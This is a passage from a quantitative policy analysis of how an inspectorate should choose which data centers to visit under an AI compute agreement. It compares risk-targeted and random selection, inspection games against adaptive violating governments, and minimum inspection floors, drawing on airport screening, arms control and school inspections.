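| Proportional | 69.0% | 3.4% | 13.8 / 6.2 | 1.13 |
| Highest scores | 100% | 0% | 20 / 0 | 1.60 |

Inspectors who choose sites uniformly at random find something in about 21% of years, compared with about 81% for those who visit only flagged sites. Square-root weighting favors flagged sites but still spends two-thirds of the visits on unflagged ones, because there are nine times as many of them. As a result, it achieves little more than a third of the highest possible total.

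The weighting formula can give probabilities above 100% when the quota is large relative to the number of high scores. With 30 visits instead of 20, proportional weighting would give each flagged site an inspection probability of 103%. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, found this error in published work on passenger screening. Meng's correction for square-root weighting is to visit the highest-scoring sites with certainty and divide the remaining visits among the others by the same formula. This correction also works for proportional weighting.

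The inspectorate also needs a way to draw exactly 20 sites with these unequal chances. One method is to lay the sites end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its inspection probability, so that the whole line has length 20. The inspectorate picks a random starting point between 0 and 1 and selects the site at that point, then the site one unit further on, and so on to the end. A site with length 0.69 has a 69% chance of selection, and no site can be selected twice.

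### When the scores are wrong

All these figures depend on flagged sites being 20 times as likely as unflagged ones to be in violation. Suppose the inspectorate sets its inspection probabilities using that ratio, but the true ratio is lower. To keep the comparison fair, the total stays at 2.9 expected violations, and only the split between flagged and unflagged sites changes.

| True risk at a flagged site, relative to an unflagged one | Uniform | Square-root | Proportional | Highest scores |
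|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Twice | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| The same | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Half | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

If flagged sites are only twice as likely to violate, each has a 2.6% chance of violating and each unflagged site has a 1.3% chance. The 20 flagged sites then account for 0.53 of the 2.9 expected violations, and visiting all of them finds 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.42 on average. That is 1.8 times as many as uniform selection finds, compared with 6.9 times when the scores are right. If flagged sites are actually *r* times as likely to violate, visiting only them in this example finds 10*r*/(*r* + 9) times as many violations as uniform selection. This multiple rises quickly at first but can never exceed 10, because uniform selection already reaches a tenth of all sites.

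Exaggerated scores still help a little, and worthless ones do no worse than uniform selection, at least by this measure. Targeting does worse only when flagged sites are less likely to be in violation than unflagged ones. That could happen if a rival government supplied false tips about compliant sites, or if the sites with the most to hide were also the best at suppressing warning signs. Overconfidence in the scores is the more likely problem. An inspectorate that promised its member governments 1.6 detections a year would deliver about one every two and a half years if the true ratio were 2.

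### Press's search for a single offender

According to a well-known argument, strong targeting is wasteful even when the risk scores are perfect. The computer scientist William Press made this argument in 2009 in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. He considered a population with exactly one offender, in which each person's probability of being the offender is known. An official checks people one at a time, choosing each at random and keeping no record of earlier checks, until the offender is found. Press had airport screening in mind, but according to Badger, in *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn't Work*, he came across the idea in computational biology.

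Let *p* be the probability that a given site is the one in violation, and *q* the probability that it is checked next. Across all sites, the *p*'s add up to 1, and so do the *q*'s. We assume for now that a check of the violating site always finds the violation.

If the violation is at a site with probability *q* of being checked each time, finding it takes 1/*q* checks on average, just as it takes six throws on average to roll a six. Inspectors don't know which site it is, so they have to average over all the possibilities:

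average number of checks = sum over all sites of *p*/*q*

With uniform selection among *N* sites, every *q* is 1/*N*. Each term becomes *N* × *p*, and since the *p*'s add up to 1, the total is *N*.

With proportional weighting, *q* equals *p* at every site. Each of the *N* terms is then 1, so the total is again *N*, and using the scores does not lower the average.

To find the best weights, imagine moving a tiny amount of checking probability from one site to another. Adding a small amount to a site's *q* shortens the average search by about *p*/*q*² times that amount, and taking it away lengthens the search by as much. If *p*/*q*² is larger at one site than at another, inspectors can improve the search by shifting probability toward it. They can improve no further once *p*/*q*² is the same everywhere, which means that *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*:

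best *q* = √*p* ÷ (sum of √*p* over all sites)

Putting this back into the sum gives an average of (sum of √*p*)² checks, which never exceeds *N* and equals it only if all sites are equally likely. Scientific American's *Face Value* applies the result to travelers, where someone nine times as likely to be a terrorist should get three times as many screenings. *Optimal potentials for diffusive search strategies* (Kuśmierz, Bier and Gudowska-Nowak, 2016) reports that engineers already knew the same rule from scheduling data broadcasts and copying files across peer-to-peer networks.

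The saving comes from finding the target sooner when it is in an unlikely place. In an example from *Optimal random search for a single hidden target* (Snider, 2010), the target is in one of two places, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. A searcher who matches these probabilities needs 0.99/0.99 + 0.01/0.01 = 2 looks on average. Half of that average comes from the 1% of cases in which the target is in the unlikely place and takes an average of 100 looks to find. Looking in the likely place 98% of the time cuts the overall average to about 1.5. The square-root rule lowers this share to 91% and the average to 1.2.

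Suppose exactly one of the 200 data centers is in violation, and each flagged site is 20 times as likely to be the violator as each unflagged site. Uniform selection and proportional weighting both take 200 checks on average to find it, and square-root weighting takes 125.

This is compatible with the four-rule comparison, where proportional weighting found almost five times as many violations as uniform selection. That comparison counted the violations found in one year, while this calculation averages the number of checks needed to find a violation. The violation is at a flagged site 69% of the time, and inspectors using proportional weighting then find it after an average of 29 checks. In the other 31% of cases, they need an average of 580. Those long searches raise the overall average to 200 but have little effect on the number of violations found in one year.

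Inaccurate scores also worsen results more under Press's measure. He told Badger that if the probabilities are wrong, strong profiling does worse than random sampling, which needs no data and so is unaffected by such errors. In the example, if flagged sites are only twice as likely to be in violation but inspectors use weights of 20 to 1, the average search takes 480 checks instead of 200. By the yearly count, the same weights still detect more violations than uniform selection, 0.36 against 0.23.

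Press assumes exactly one violation, but the worked example has 2.9 expected violations. With several violations, the sum of *p*/*q* is the expected total of the separate waits for each of them, so square-root weighting minimizes the average wait per violation. It does not minimize the time to find the first one, although Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a blog post that derives the rule, argues that it does. Inspectors who want to find any one violation as soon as possible should concentrate more on the likely sites than square-root weighting does.

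### Inspectors who keep records

Press's result depends on officials not remembering whom they have checked. That assumption is reasonable for airports, where officials are unlikely to recognize a passenger they cleared a month earlier. It fits data centers poorly, because they have fixed addresses and an inspectorate would keep a file on every visit.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, analyze 16 versions of the search for a target, which differ in whether inspectors can choose the order of inspection, recognize the target reliably, avoid repeats and remember results. When inspectors can choose the order and always recognize the target, they should inspect in order from the highest probability to the lowest. Press reaches the same conclusion, but calls this the "authoritarian" strategy because a government would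 have to list all its citizens and screen them one by one. Inspectors of declared data centers get their list from the agreement.

| Search for one violating site among 200 | Average number of visits |
|---|---|
| No records, uniform or proportional weights | 200 |
| No records, square-root weights | 125 |
| Records, random order without repeats | 100.5 |
| Records, highest scores first | 42 |

Keeping records of past inspections reduces the number of visits needed more than choosing good weights does. Inspectors who ignore the risk scores but never visit a site twice need fewer visits on average than inspectors who use perfect scores optimally but don't track where they have been.

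Inspectors can miss a violation, so a clean result lowers a site's score but doesn't clear the site. If a visit has a 0.8 probability of detecting an existing violation, one clean visit to a flagged site reduces the chance of violation from 10% to 2.2%. That is still more than four times the 0.5% at an unflagged site, so inspectors should revisit the flagged site before turning to unflagged ones. A second clean result lowers the chance to 0.44%, just below that of an unflagged site. If nothing else changed, inspectors with 20 visits a year should therefore spend two years on the flagged sites and the next nine on the other 180. This assumes, as Hoogstrate and Klaassen do, that a repeat visit has the same chance of success as the first. If inspectors missed a violation because the operator falsified logs, they may well miss it again by checking the same logs, so they should move on sooner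 or check something different.

When inspections can miss violations, the square-root rule also sets different priorities from maximizing the yearly count of detections. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that the best memoryless weights are the square root of the ratio of *p* to the detection probability. If two sites are equally suspicious, but visits find 20% of violations at one and 80% at the other, the first would get twice as many checks because the search has to continue until it succeeds. Inspectors who want the most detections this year would instead favor the second site, where violations are easier to find.

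Meng objects to using average search time as a goal. An attacker who gets through an airport checkpoint boards the plane, so catching him on a later trip is no use. The relevant measure is his chance of getting through that one checkpoint. In Meng's example, there are 880 passengers, one of them a terrorist, and enough staff to screen 220. The terrorist has a 75% chance of escaping under uniform selection, 33.75% under square-root weighting, and 15% if staff screen the 220 people most likely to be the terrorist. A government that needs only one undisturbed training run is in much the same position as the attacker, so the yearly count is a better guide than the average search time.

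The conclusion changes if staff check over many rounds, must use the same probabilities each time, and can't remember whom they have already checked. Meng shows that the rule with the lowest chance of escape then moves toward uniform selection as the number of rounds grows. After many rounds, the offenders still at large are mostly those staff hardly ever check.

### Cheating that starts after a visit

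A clean inspection record becomes less reliable over time. As Ansari notes, physical inspections cannot provide continuous monitoring, so an operator can start a forbidden training run the day after the inspectors leave. Suppose a flagged site has a 2.2% chance of violation after one clean visit, and a compliant site of this kind has a 2% chance of starting to cheat within the next year. The flagged site's risk is then back up to about 4% when inspectors choose next year's visits. They should raise each site's risk score as time passes since its last visit, and raise it faster at sites where the signs suggest a stronger motive to cheat.

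Whether this recreates the problem of Press's forgetful official depends on how long violations last. If they begin and end within a year, last year's records are of little use, but each year is a separate problem with one round of visits, so visiting the facilities with the highest scores finds the most violations.

If violations last until somebody finds them, inspectors may care more about how long they go on. At a site that gets *n* evenly spaced visits a year, a new violation goes on for an average of 1/(2*n*) years before the next visit. The average over all new violations is the sum of each site's share of them divided by 2*n*. Apart from the factor of 2, this has the same form as the sum of *p*/*q*, so square-root weighting gives the shortest average, even for inspectors with perfect records.

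Suppose a new violation is 20 times as likely to start at a flagged site as at an unflagged one, and inspectors always detect violations when they visit. Under the square-root rule, they would visit each flagged site about every three years and each unflagged site every 13 or 14. A new violation would last 3.1 years on average, compared with 5 years if inspectors visited all sites equally often or in proportion to risk. If they visited only flagged sites, violations there would end after six months on average, but the 31% that start at unflagged sites would never end.

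At data centers, the square-root rule fits a lasting violation, such as a permanently undeclared cluster inside a declared building, much better than a training run that is over in a few months.

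## When violators move to sites that are rarely inspected

A company with a single data center can only cheat there, so inspectors can reasonably treat its chance of violation as fixed when they decide whom to visit. A government that controls dozens of sites can choose where to do a forbidden training run, and it will prefer a site that inspectors seldom visit. That choice is enough to reverse the ranking of the four selection rules.

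### What a government can learn about its chances

Some of the information may be public. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, choose among thousands of ordinary chemical plants by a published formula. From 2002 to 2007, the formula's first step gave every country with such plants the same chance of being selected. According to *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018), 77 countries had declared plants of the relevant kind by the end of 2006, and inspectors were making nearly 100 visits a year. A country could expect about 1.3 visits a year. If it had 10 plants, the average chance for each was about 13% a year, and if it had 400, about 0.3%. These are only averages, because the second step favored some plants over others within a country. But a government could work them out without secret information.

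Past visits reveal more, especially to a government that can pool records from many sites. Suppose one government controls 60 of the 200 declared sites in the worked example, 6 of them flagged and 54 not. It may not know the risk scores, but it can sort its sites by size, owner or past discrepancies and see which kinds inspectors visit. If inspectors go only to flagged sites, none of the 54 will be visited in three years. From those 162 site-years without a visit, the government could conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly inspection probability at such sites is below about 1.8%. An operator with one unvisited site could conclude only that the probability is below about 63% after the same three years.

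Inspectors can't do much to prevent this kind of learning, because the people at a site notice when inspectors arrive. For this reason, *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes on-site visits from remote surveillance, which an operator may be unable to observe. The operator can revise its plans after each visit, but the inspectorate may be slower to revise its own. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study of nuclear inspections for the European Commission, leaves out models in which inspectors revise their plan during the year, because these revisions would cause inspectorates considerable organizational problems.

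### The four rules when violations move

In the worked example, the 20 flagged sites account for 2.0 of the 2.9 expected violations. Suppose all of these move to unflagged sites and the inspectorate, not having noticed, keeps its inspection probabilities as they were. Expected detections are then 0.8 × 2.9 × the inspection probability of an unflagged site:

- **Uniform selection:** 0.8 × 2.9 × 10% = 0.23
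- **Square-root weighting:** 0.8 × 2.9 × 7.4% = 0.17
- **Proportional weighting:** 0.8 × 2.9 × 3.4% = 0.08
- **Visiting the highest scores:** 0.8 × 2.9 × 0% = 0

The ranking is now the reverse of what it was when violations did not move. Uniform selection finds as many violations as before because it does not use the flags.

Violators probably wouldn't move every violation, because some operators have only one site and some governments won't have worked out the pattern. The table gives expected detections when only a share of the violations at flagged sites moves.

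| Share that moves | Uniform | Square-root | Proportional | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Half | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Three-quarters | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 85.5% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| All | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |

The rules break even when both types of site violate equally often, because it then makes no difference where inspectors go. If *s* is the share that moves, this happens when

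(2 − 2*s*) ÷ 20 = (0.9 + 2*s*) ÷ 180

which gives *s* = 0.855. The figure is high because there are so many unflagged sites. They can take in 1.7 extra violations before each of them is as risky as a flagged site.

Expected detections favor targeting until about 85% of the violations at flagged sites have moved, but this measure counts every violation equally. The violators who move are the ones who control many sites and have studied the inspectors, and they are probably the governments of greatest concern under the agreement. If half of the violations move and inspectors visit only flagged sites, they still find 0.80 violations a year on average, but they cannot find the 1.9 at unflagged sites.

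An inspectorate that noticed the move could inspect the unflagged sites instead, but the violators could then move back. Neither side can settle on a fixed list of sites, so the inspectorate needs inspection probabilities that still work well after violators have responded to them.

### Equalizing the violator's gain

Mathematicians have studied such problems since the early 1960s using inspection games, which are models in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who may break the rules and who plans any violation strategically. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase of this work to studies of a nuclear test ban between 1961 and 1968.

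In a simple version, the violator cheats at one site. If inspectors miss the violation, the violator gets the site's violation value, and if they detect it, the violator gets nothing. The expected gain from cheating at a site is then

violation value × (1 − inspection probability × detection probability)

The violator picks the site with the largest gain, and the inspectorate wants to make that gain as small as possible. If one site offers more than any other, the violator will go there, so visits elsewhere don't reduce the gain and the inspectorate should shift some of them to that site. It can keep doing this until the gain is the same at every site worth using for a violation. It makes no visits to sites that would offer less than this even with no inspections.

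If all 200 sites have the same value, the result is uniform selection. Now suppose 20 sites have a violation value of 4 and the other 180 have a value of 1. With a detection probability of 0.8 and 20 visits, the inspection probability *p* at a valuable site and *q* at an ordinary one must satisfy

4 × (1 − 0.8*p*) = 1 × (1 − 0.8*q*)

20*p* + 180*q* = 20

The solution is *p* = 0.94 and *q* = 0.007. The valuable sites receive almost 19 of the 20 visits, and an ordinary site receives one every 148 years on average. The violator gains 0.995 wherever it cheats. At a valuable site, it could have gained 3.68 under uniform selection and 3.02 under selection in proportion to value.

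If the valuable sites are worth 6 instead of 4, the rule assigns no inspections to ordinary sites. Even when inspectors visit every valuable site, a violator there has a 20% chance of going undetected and so expects to gain 1.2, more than the full value of an ordinary site. The threshold is a value of 5, at which the expected gain equals the value of an ordinary site.

So heavy targeting can be the best response even to a violator who knows all the probabilities. But the rule targets sites by how much a violation there would be worth, regardless of how suspicious they look. A military link could justify many more visits because it raises that value, while a site with several warning signs but few chips might get none. Canty and Avenhaus (1996), in *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities*, reach a similar general result for arms control, deriving the best inspection probabilities for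 locations within a country from a subjective assessment of each location's importance.

The exact inspection probabilities depend heavily on how reliably a visit detects a violation. If visits always detected violations, the probabilities would be 76% at the valuable sites and 2.7% at the ordinary ones. If the detection probability were 0.75 or less, the ordinary sites would get no visits. AI inspections could easily fall below that level when an operator is trying to deceive the inspectors. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. The top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring meant to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues call their highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

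A government might also cheat at several sites in the same year. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, study a similar problem in smuggling. A smuggler spreads illegal goods of different values over locations that can each hold a limited amount, while an inspector assigns teams and scanners of varying quality. Neither knows exactly what the other has. The inspector does best by dividing the locations into zones, making the chance of detection equal within each zone, and leaving some locations uninspected.

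McCann and Dahan also find that the inspector gains nothing by hiding how good its equipment is, because neither side's best strategy depends on the equipment's quality. Intelligence, however, remains valuable against an opponent who adapts. Using data on drug seizures and container traffic, they estimate that less uncertainty about the volume of shipments could raise the value of drugs seized by up to $20.04 million a year at California's ports and $7.38 million at Florida's. This intelligence is about how much a smuggler is moving, which the smuggler can't change simply by choosing another port.

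### Announcing a random rule

So far the violator has lost nothing by being caught except the gain itself. In practice, a government would also risk sanctions, or the other side's withdrawal from the agreement. With such a penalty, the inspectorate may be able to make cheating unprofitable everywhere. A violator who weighs gains against losses will comply at a site if

chance of detection ≥ violation value ÷ (violation value + penalty)

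For a site with a value of 1 and a penalty of 9, the required chance of detection is 10%. If a visit finds 80% of violations, the inspection probability has to be 12.5%.

Inspectors would have trouble deterring cheating if they chose this probability each year and kept it secret, because visits cost money and use up political goodwill. If they were confident that the government would comply, they would be tempted to skip the visit, and the government, expecting that, would be tempted to cheat. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* analyzes a game in which both sides choose at the same time. The game has three possible equilibria (outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice), and none of them guarantees compliance.

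One solution to this problem is inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). The inspector promises to visit with a given probability and lets a random device decide, in a way the other side can verify. The government then knows that good behavior will not lead to fewer visits. If the probability is even slightly above the threshold, compliance is the government's best choice.

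von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Michael Maschler and extends it to repeated violations. The inspector uses the same probabilities with and without the commitment. Only the other side's behavior changes, from cheating some of the time to complying as long as inspections remain. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, find that announcing the procedure also leads to legal behavior when inspections can raise false alarms, under what they call reasonable assumptions.

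The announced probabilities still have to be high enough to deter cheating. The table uses the earlier example of 20 sites of value 4 and 180 of value 1, and shows how large a penalty the inspectorate would need to deter cheating at all 200 sites with 20 visits. The penalty is in the same units as the values.

| Rule | Inspection probability, valuable site | Inspection probability, ordinary site | Penalty needed |
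|---|---|---|---|
| Equalizing rule without a penalty | 94% | 0.7% | 184 |
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 46 |
| Proportional to value | 31% | 7.7% | 15.3 |
| Lowest penalty possible | 27% | 8.1% | 14.4 |

The rule that was best without a penalty is by far the worst here, because it leaves ordinary sites almost uninspected, which only an enormous penalty could offset. The rule that needs the smallest penalty still favors valuable sites, but only by about three to one. Inspectors should therefore spread their visits much more evenly if detection has serious consequences than if it merely stops the violation. If the penalty rises in proportion to the gain, as von Stengel assumes, the required chance of detection is the same at every site, and uniform selection deters best.

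**Perceived risk.** What deters a government is its own view of the odds. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, build their analysis on this point and include the risk of false accusations. They give undetected cheating a value of 1 and a false accusation a value of 0. Honest compliance and cheating that leads to a challenge lie in between. A government complies if

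*x* × (1 − value of challenged cheating) + *y* × value of accepted compliance > 1

where *x* is the probability that inspectors respond to a real violation and *y* is the probability that they leave a compliant country alone. Suppose a government puts accepted compliance at 0.9 and challenged cheating at 0.2. If false accusations never happen, a 12.5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If 1 in 10 compliant countries faces a false accusation, the chance has to be almost 24%, because honesty no longer protects the government from trouble. An inspectorate that acts on every weak warning sign could therefore weaken deterrence while finding more violations.

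In von Stengel's model, a government that can count visits complies while inspections remain and cheats once the inspector has used them all. Suppose a year has three periods and one visit, the visit always detects a violation in progress, and the penalty equals the gain from cheating. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with probability 25%, in the second with 25%, and in the third with 50%. In half of all years, the visit therefore comes in the first or second period, and the government can cheat safely afterwards.

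The worked example has the same weakness, since each site receives at most one visit a year. Once inspectors have visited a site in January, it is the safest place to cheat for the rest of the year. Careful record-keeping adds to the problem if it leads to a predictable cycle. If inspectors spent two years on the flagged sites and the next nine on the others, an adaptive violator would know which sites were not due for a visit. An inspectorate could instead draw sites every month and leave recently visited ones in the draw. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall inspection frequency, with a public random device, instead of a fixed number of visits.

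Some violators may never learn the inspection probabilities, and an inspectorate can't be sure which ones have. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows that this often doesn't matter. The paper studies defenders who protect targets against an attacker. Police at Los Angeles International Airport use a program based on this kind of model to help place road checkpoints and dog patrols. If the attacker strikes only one target, and defenders are free to leave out any target they could have covered, the best rule to announce is also a best response to an attacker who can't observe it. Inspections of separate data centers meet the second condition.

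The result often fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once, as a government with many sites could. In simulated games of that type, Korzhyk and colleagues found that the best rule to announce was often the wrong one to use against an attacker who couldn't observe it. An inspectorate facing such a government has to either judge how much the government knows about the inspection probabilities or remove the doubt by announcing them. It can announce them without publishing the evidence behind each score.

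### Dividing effort among countries

An inspectorate must also decide how thoroughly to inspect each site and how to divide its staff among countries. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004), motivated by the IAEA's work under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, studies how an inspector can best divide a fixed amount of effort between two parties that act independently. The best division depends on how the probability of detection rises with effort.

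If the first days of inspection are the most productive, the inspector should divide the effort between both countries in a fixed split rather than choose one at random. Suppose a full team detects 80% of violations and half a team detects 60%. Sending half the team to each country gives a 60% chance of detecting a violation in each. Sending the full team to one country chosen at random gives only a 40% chance in each (half of 80%).

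If inspectors find little until they have done a great deal of work, they should concentrate on one country, chosen at random. Suppose a full team detects 80% of violations in a country, but half a team detects only 20%. Splitting the team between two countries gives a 20% chance of detection in each, while sending the full team to one of them by lottery gives a 40% chance in each. Neither country knows in advance which will be inspected, so both face the higher risk.

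Data center inspections probably include both kinds of work. A small team can count chips in a sample of racks and quickly get a fair idea of whether the register is accurate. Finding out whether a forbidden training run took place may require checking many logs and re-running workloads, and doing only half of that work may prove nothing. If so, inspectors could make short visits to many sites to count chips, and draw lots to choose a few sites for thorough investigation.

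Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that limiting in advance how inspectors can divide their effort can be very inefficient. In the second example, a treaty clause promising both countries equal attention every year would cut the chance of detection from 40% to 20%. Governments like such clauses because they look fair. A lottery with equal odds is also fair, though it may be harder to defend in a year when one country gets all the inspectors.

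The two-party model is less suited to 60 data centers under one government, because their operators don't decide independently. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (Ward and Schneider, 2016) comes closer. It allocates a limited inspection budget within and across nuclear facilities when the state itself may be behind the violation. The chances of detection in its game come from a simulation of violations at a uranium enrichment plant instead of a guess. An AI inspectorate would need a similar simulation before it could tell which of its tasks work well with thin coverage and which need a full team.

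### Airport screening with strategic attackers

Aviation security had an earlier dispute over whether attackers could adapt to targeting. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials wanted computers to choose passengers for extra screening. Critics replied that a terrorist group could send its members on ordinary trips, see which of them were not selected, and use those members for the attack. They argued that with a large enough group, profiling would do no better than random selection.

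*How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (Martonosi and Barnett, 2006) shows that learning about a screening system can discourage an attacker as well as help one. In its example, ordinary screening stops 20% of attacks, and the extra screening given to flagged passengers stops 85%. A lone terrorist has a 60% chance of being flagged and will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a trial trip, he estimates that chance at 41% and attacks. If he takes a trial trip and is flagged, he gives up, because his chance would be only 15%. If he isn't flagged, he attacks with an 80% chance of success. The trial trip therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32% (0.4 × 0.8).

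This applies best to a company with one data center, which may be deterred when it learns that inspectors visit sites like its own. A government with 54 unflagged sites can move the violation to one of them, which is the situation the critics had in mind.

Martonosi and Barnett also ask what a security agency should improve first. If random extra checks are rare, the chance of stopping an attacker is roughly

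ordinary detection + (chance of a flag × extra detection from the second screening)

Their tentative guesses are 20% for ordinary detection, 50% for the chance of a flag and 30 percentage points for the extra detection after a flag, which gives 35% in total. Raising ordinary detection by five points would lift the total to 40%, compared with 36.5% for the same increase in the chance of a flag and 37.5% for the same increase in the extra detection. Better ordinary screening helps most because everyone goes through it. Deterrence can add to the effect. If the minimum success rate attackers require is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%, raising ordinary detection by five points cuts the chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%.

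At data centers, equipment that works at every declared site, such as cameras and power meters, is the counterpart of ordinary screening. An inspectorate might gain more from spending on better meters everywhere than on better risk scores, particularly against violators who can avoid flagged sites. Martonosi and Barnett don't offer their results as policy recommendations, because nobody knows the true numbers.

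A later model, in *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security*, gives results more favorable to profiling, even though it allows attackers to manipulate the attributes that the profiler looks at. The best system with profiling does at least as well as one without it on expected cost, the number of innocent passengers inspected and the share of attackers detected, and the benefit grows as the profiler becomes harder to manipulate. This result assumes that the agency uses the profile in the best way and knows how easily attackers can manipulate it. In the worked example, by contrast, an inspectorate that kept visiting only flagged sites after every violation had moved to unflagged ones would find nothing.

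### How far violators would really adapt

An adaptive violator who knows every probability and can cheat anywhere is a useful worst case, but few real governments would match it.

Many violators would know too little about the inspection probabilities to move to rarely inspected sites. A country with three data centers can't learn much from the inspections it receives, and risk scores change as new evidence arrives, so last year's pattern may be out of date. Nobody has data on what share of violators would work out the probabilities, so we can't say whether the share that moves would be nearer to 20% or to the break-even of 85%. The country with the most sites has the best chance of learning the pattern, and it is also likely to have the most computing power.

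Moving thousands of chips between buildings also takes time, and the cameras that Scher and Thiergart want at declared sites could record it. Baker and colleagues note that security cameras are already standard in data centers. But a government that already has enough chips at an unflagged site can run the forbidden job there without moving any hardware, though the job may run more slowly or take those chips away from other work.

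The inspectorate can take the cost of moving into account. If two sites have the same violation value, moving from a flagged site to an unflagged one gains the violator a share of that value equal to 0.8 times the difference between the sites' inspection probabilities. Under square-root weighting, violators will move only if it costs them less than 21% of the violation value. The limit is 52% under proportional weighting and 80% if inspectors visit only flagged sites. If moving costs 20% of the value, the inspectorate can keep the probabilities up to 25 percentage points apart without giving anyone a reason to move. With 20 visits, that allows probabilities of 32.5% at flagged sites and 7.5% at the others, which yields 0.57 expected detections a year, two and a half times as many as uniform selection.

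The most serious objection to the equalizing rule is that inspectors don't know the violation values. Korzhyk and colleagues concede that defenders generally don't know exactly what an attacker wants. The number of chips listed on the register for a site is a rough guide to its value, but the same number may be worth far more to one government than to another. Value may also be spread more evenly across sites than the register suggests. Baker and colleagues point to the growing success of training split over many smaller clusters. If several small sites can do the work of a large one, there is less reason to concentrate visits on the large one.

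Misjudging a site's value can leave violators with much more to gain than inspectors expect. Suppose inspectors apply the equalizing rule to the 20 sites they believe are worth 4, but one of the 180 ordinary sites is also worth 4 to the violator. The inspection probability there is 0.7%, so the violator can expect to gain 3.98. The inspectorate thought it had reduced this figure to 0.995, and uniform selection would have kept it to 3.68. One overlooked site is enough to undo the whole benefit of targeting by value. This is an argument for a random floor, although the example doesn't show how high the floor should be.

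## Setting a minimum chance of inspection for every site

Giving every site a minimum chance of inspection protects an inspectorate against mistakes it doesn't know it is making, such as giving a violating site a low risk score or misjudging which sites are valuable. It also uses up visits that could go to flagged sites. A low minimum is enough to discover that a neglected group of sites has problems, but deterring cheating takes a much higher one.

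### Schools that inspectors stopped visiting

From 2012 to 2020, England had no minimum chance of inspection for schools rated "outstanding". The government exempted them from routine inspection, and the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, visited them only if a risk assessment raised concerns or the school changed substantially. According to Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022), 1,400 of the 3,900 schools originally exempted had no inspection in that time.

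In 2021/22, after routine visits resumed, about 370 exempt schools had a full graded inspection, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Only 17% kept the top grade, 62% dropped to "good", and 21% fell below that. Ofsted had assessed their risk many times between inspections but had never judged the data bad enough to prompt a visit.

These schools were not typical, because Ofsted started with those that had waited longest. It had also changed its criteria, so a lower grade didn't always mean a worse school. Whittaker's *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* reports that 40% kept the grade in a later year. Still, a lottery with a 5% floor would have sent inspectors to about 195 of the 3,900 schools every year, and the inspectors would probably have noticed the problem long before 2021.

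### Four mixed designs

An inspectorate can set a minimum chance of inspection in several ways. These methods can all produce the same inspection probabilities on a given day, but they adjust them differently when risk scores change or the list of sites grows.

With **separate quotas**, the inspectorate reserves some visits for flagged sites and the rest for unflagged ones, then picks sites at random within each group. In the worked example, 14 visits go to flagged sites and 6 to unflagged ones, so a flagged site has a 70% chance of inspection and an unflagged site 3.3%. This guarantees the number of visits to each group but not the chance at any one site. If the number of flagged sites rises from 20 to 60, a flagged site's chance drops to 23%, although it looks as suspicious as before. Operators also have a strong reason to suppress warning signs, because losing a flag cuts a site's chance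 of a visit from 70% to 3.3%.

In a **lottery over all sites plus targeted visits**, inspectors draw 6 of the 200 sites by lot, then use the other 14 visits on flagged sites that the lottery missed. Every site has at least a 3% chance of inspection whatever its score, even if more sites are flagged. The lottery picks 0.6 flagged sites on average, so with the 14 targeted visits, each flagged site has a 73% chance of inspection. Expected detections are 1.19 a year.

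EU rules on aid to wine producers use this design. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 555/2008* (2008) requires member states to select at random 20–25% of the minimum number of producers they must check, and the rest based on risk. The stated reason for the random share is to make the sample representative, not deterrence. With 20 visits, the same share would mean four or five random visits, giving every site at least a 2–2.5% chance of inspection.

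The minimum chance of inspection is vulnerable because urgent targeted visits can use up the lottery's share. Suppose three tips arrive in October, when inspectors have made all their targeted visits but only three of the six lottery visits. Using the remaining three on the tips adds about 0.2 expected detections but cuts the minimum chance from 3% to 1.5%. Inspectors will be tempted to do this every year, because they have specific tips to follow up and nobody can see the deterrence that is lost. A rival government could also time its tips to use up the lottery visits. The inspectorate can protect the minimum by drawing the lottery sites in advance and keeping the list sealed, holding a few targeted visits in reserve for late in the year, and reporting how many lottery visits it made.

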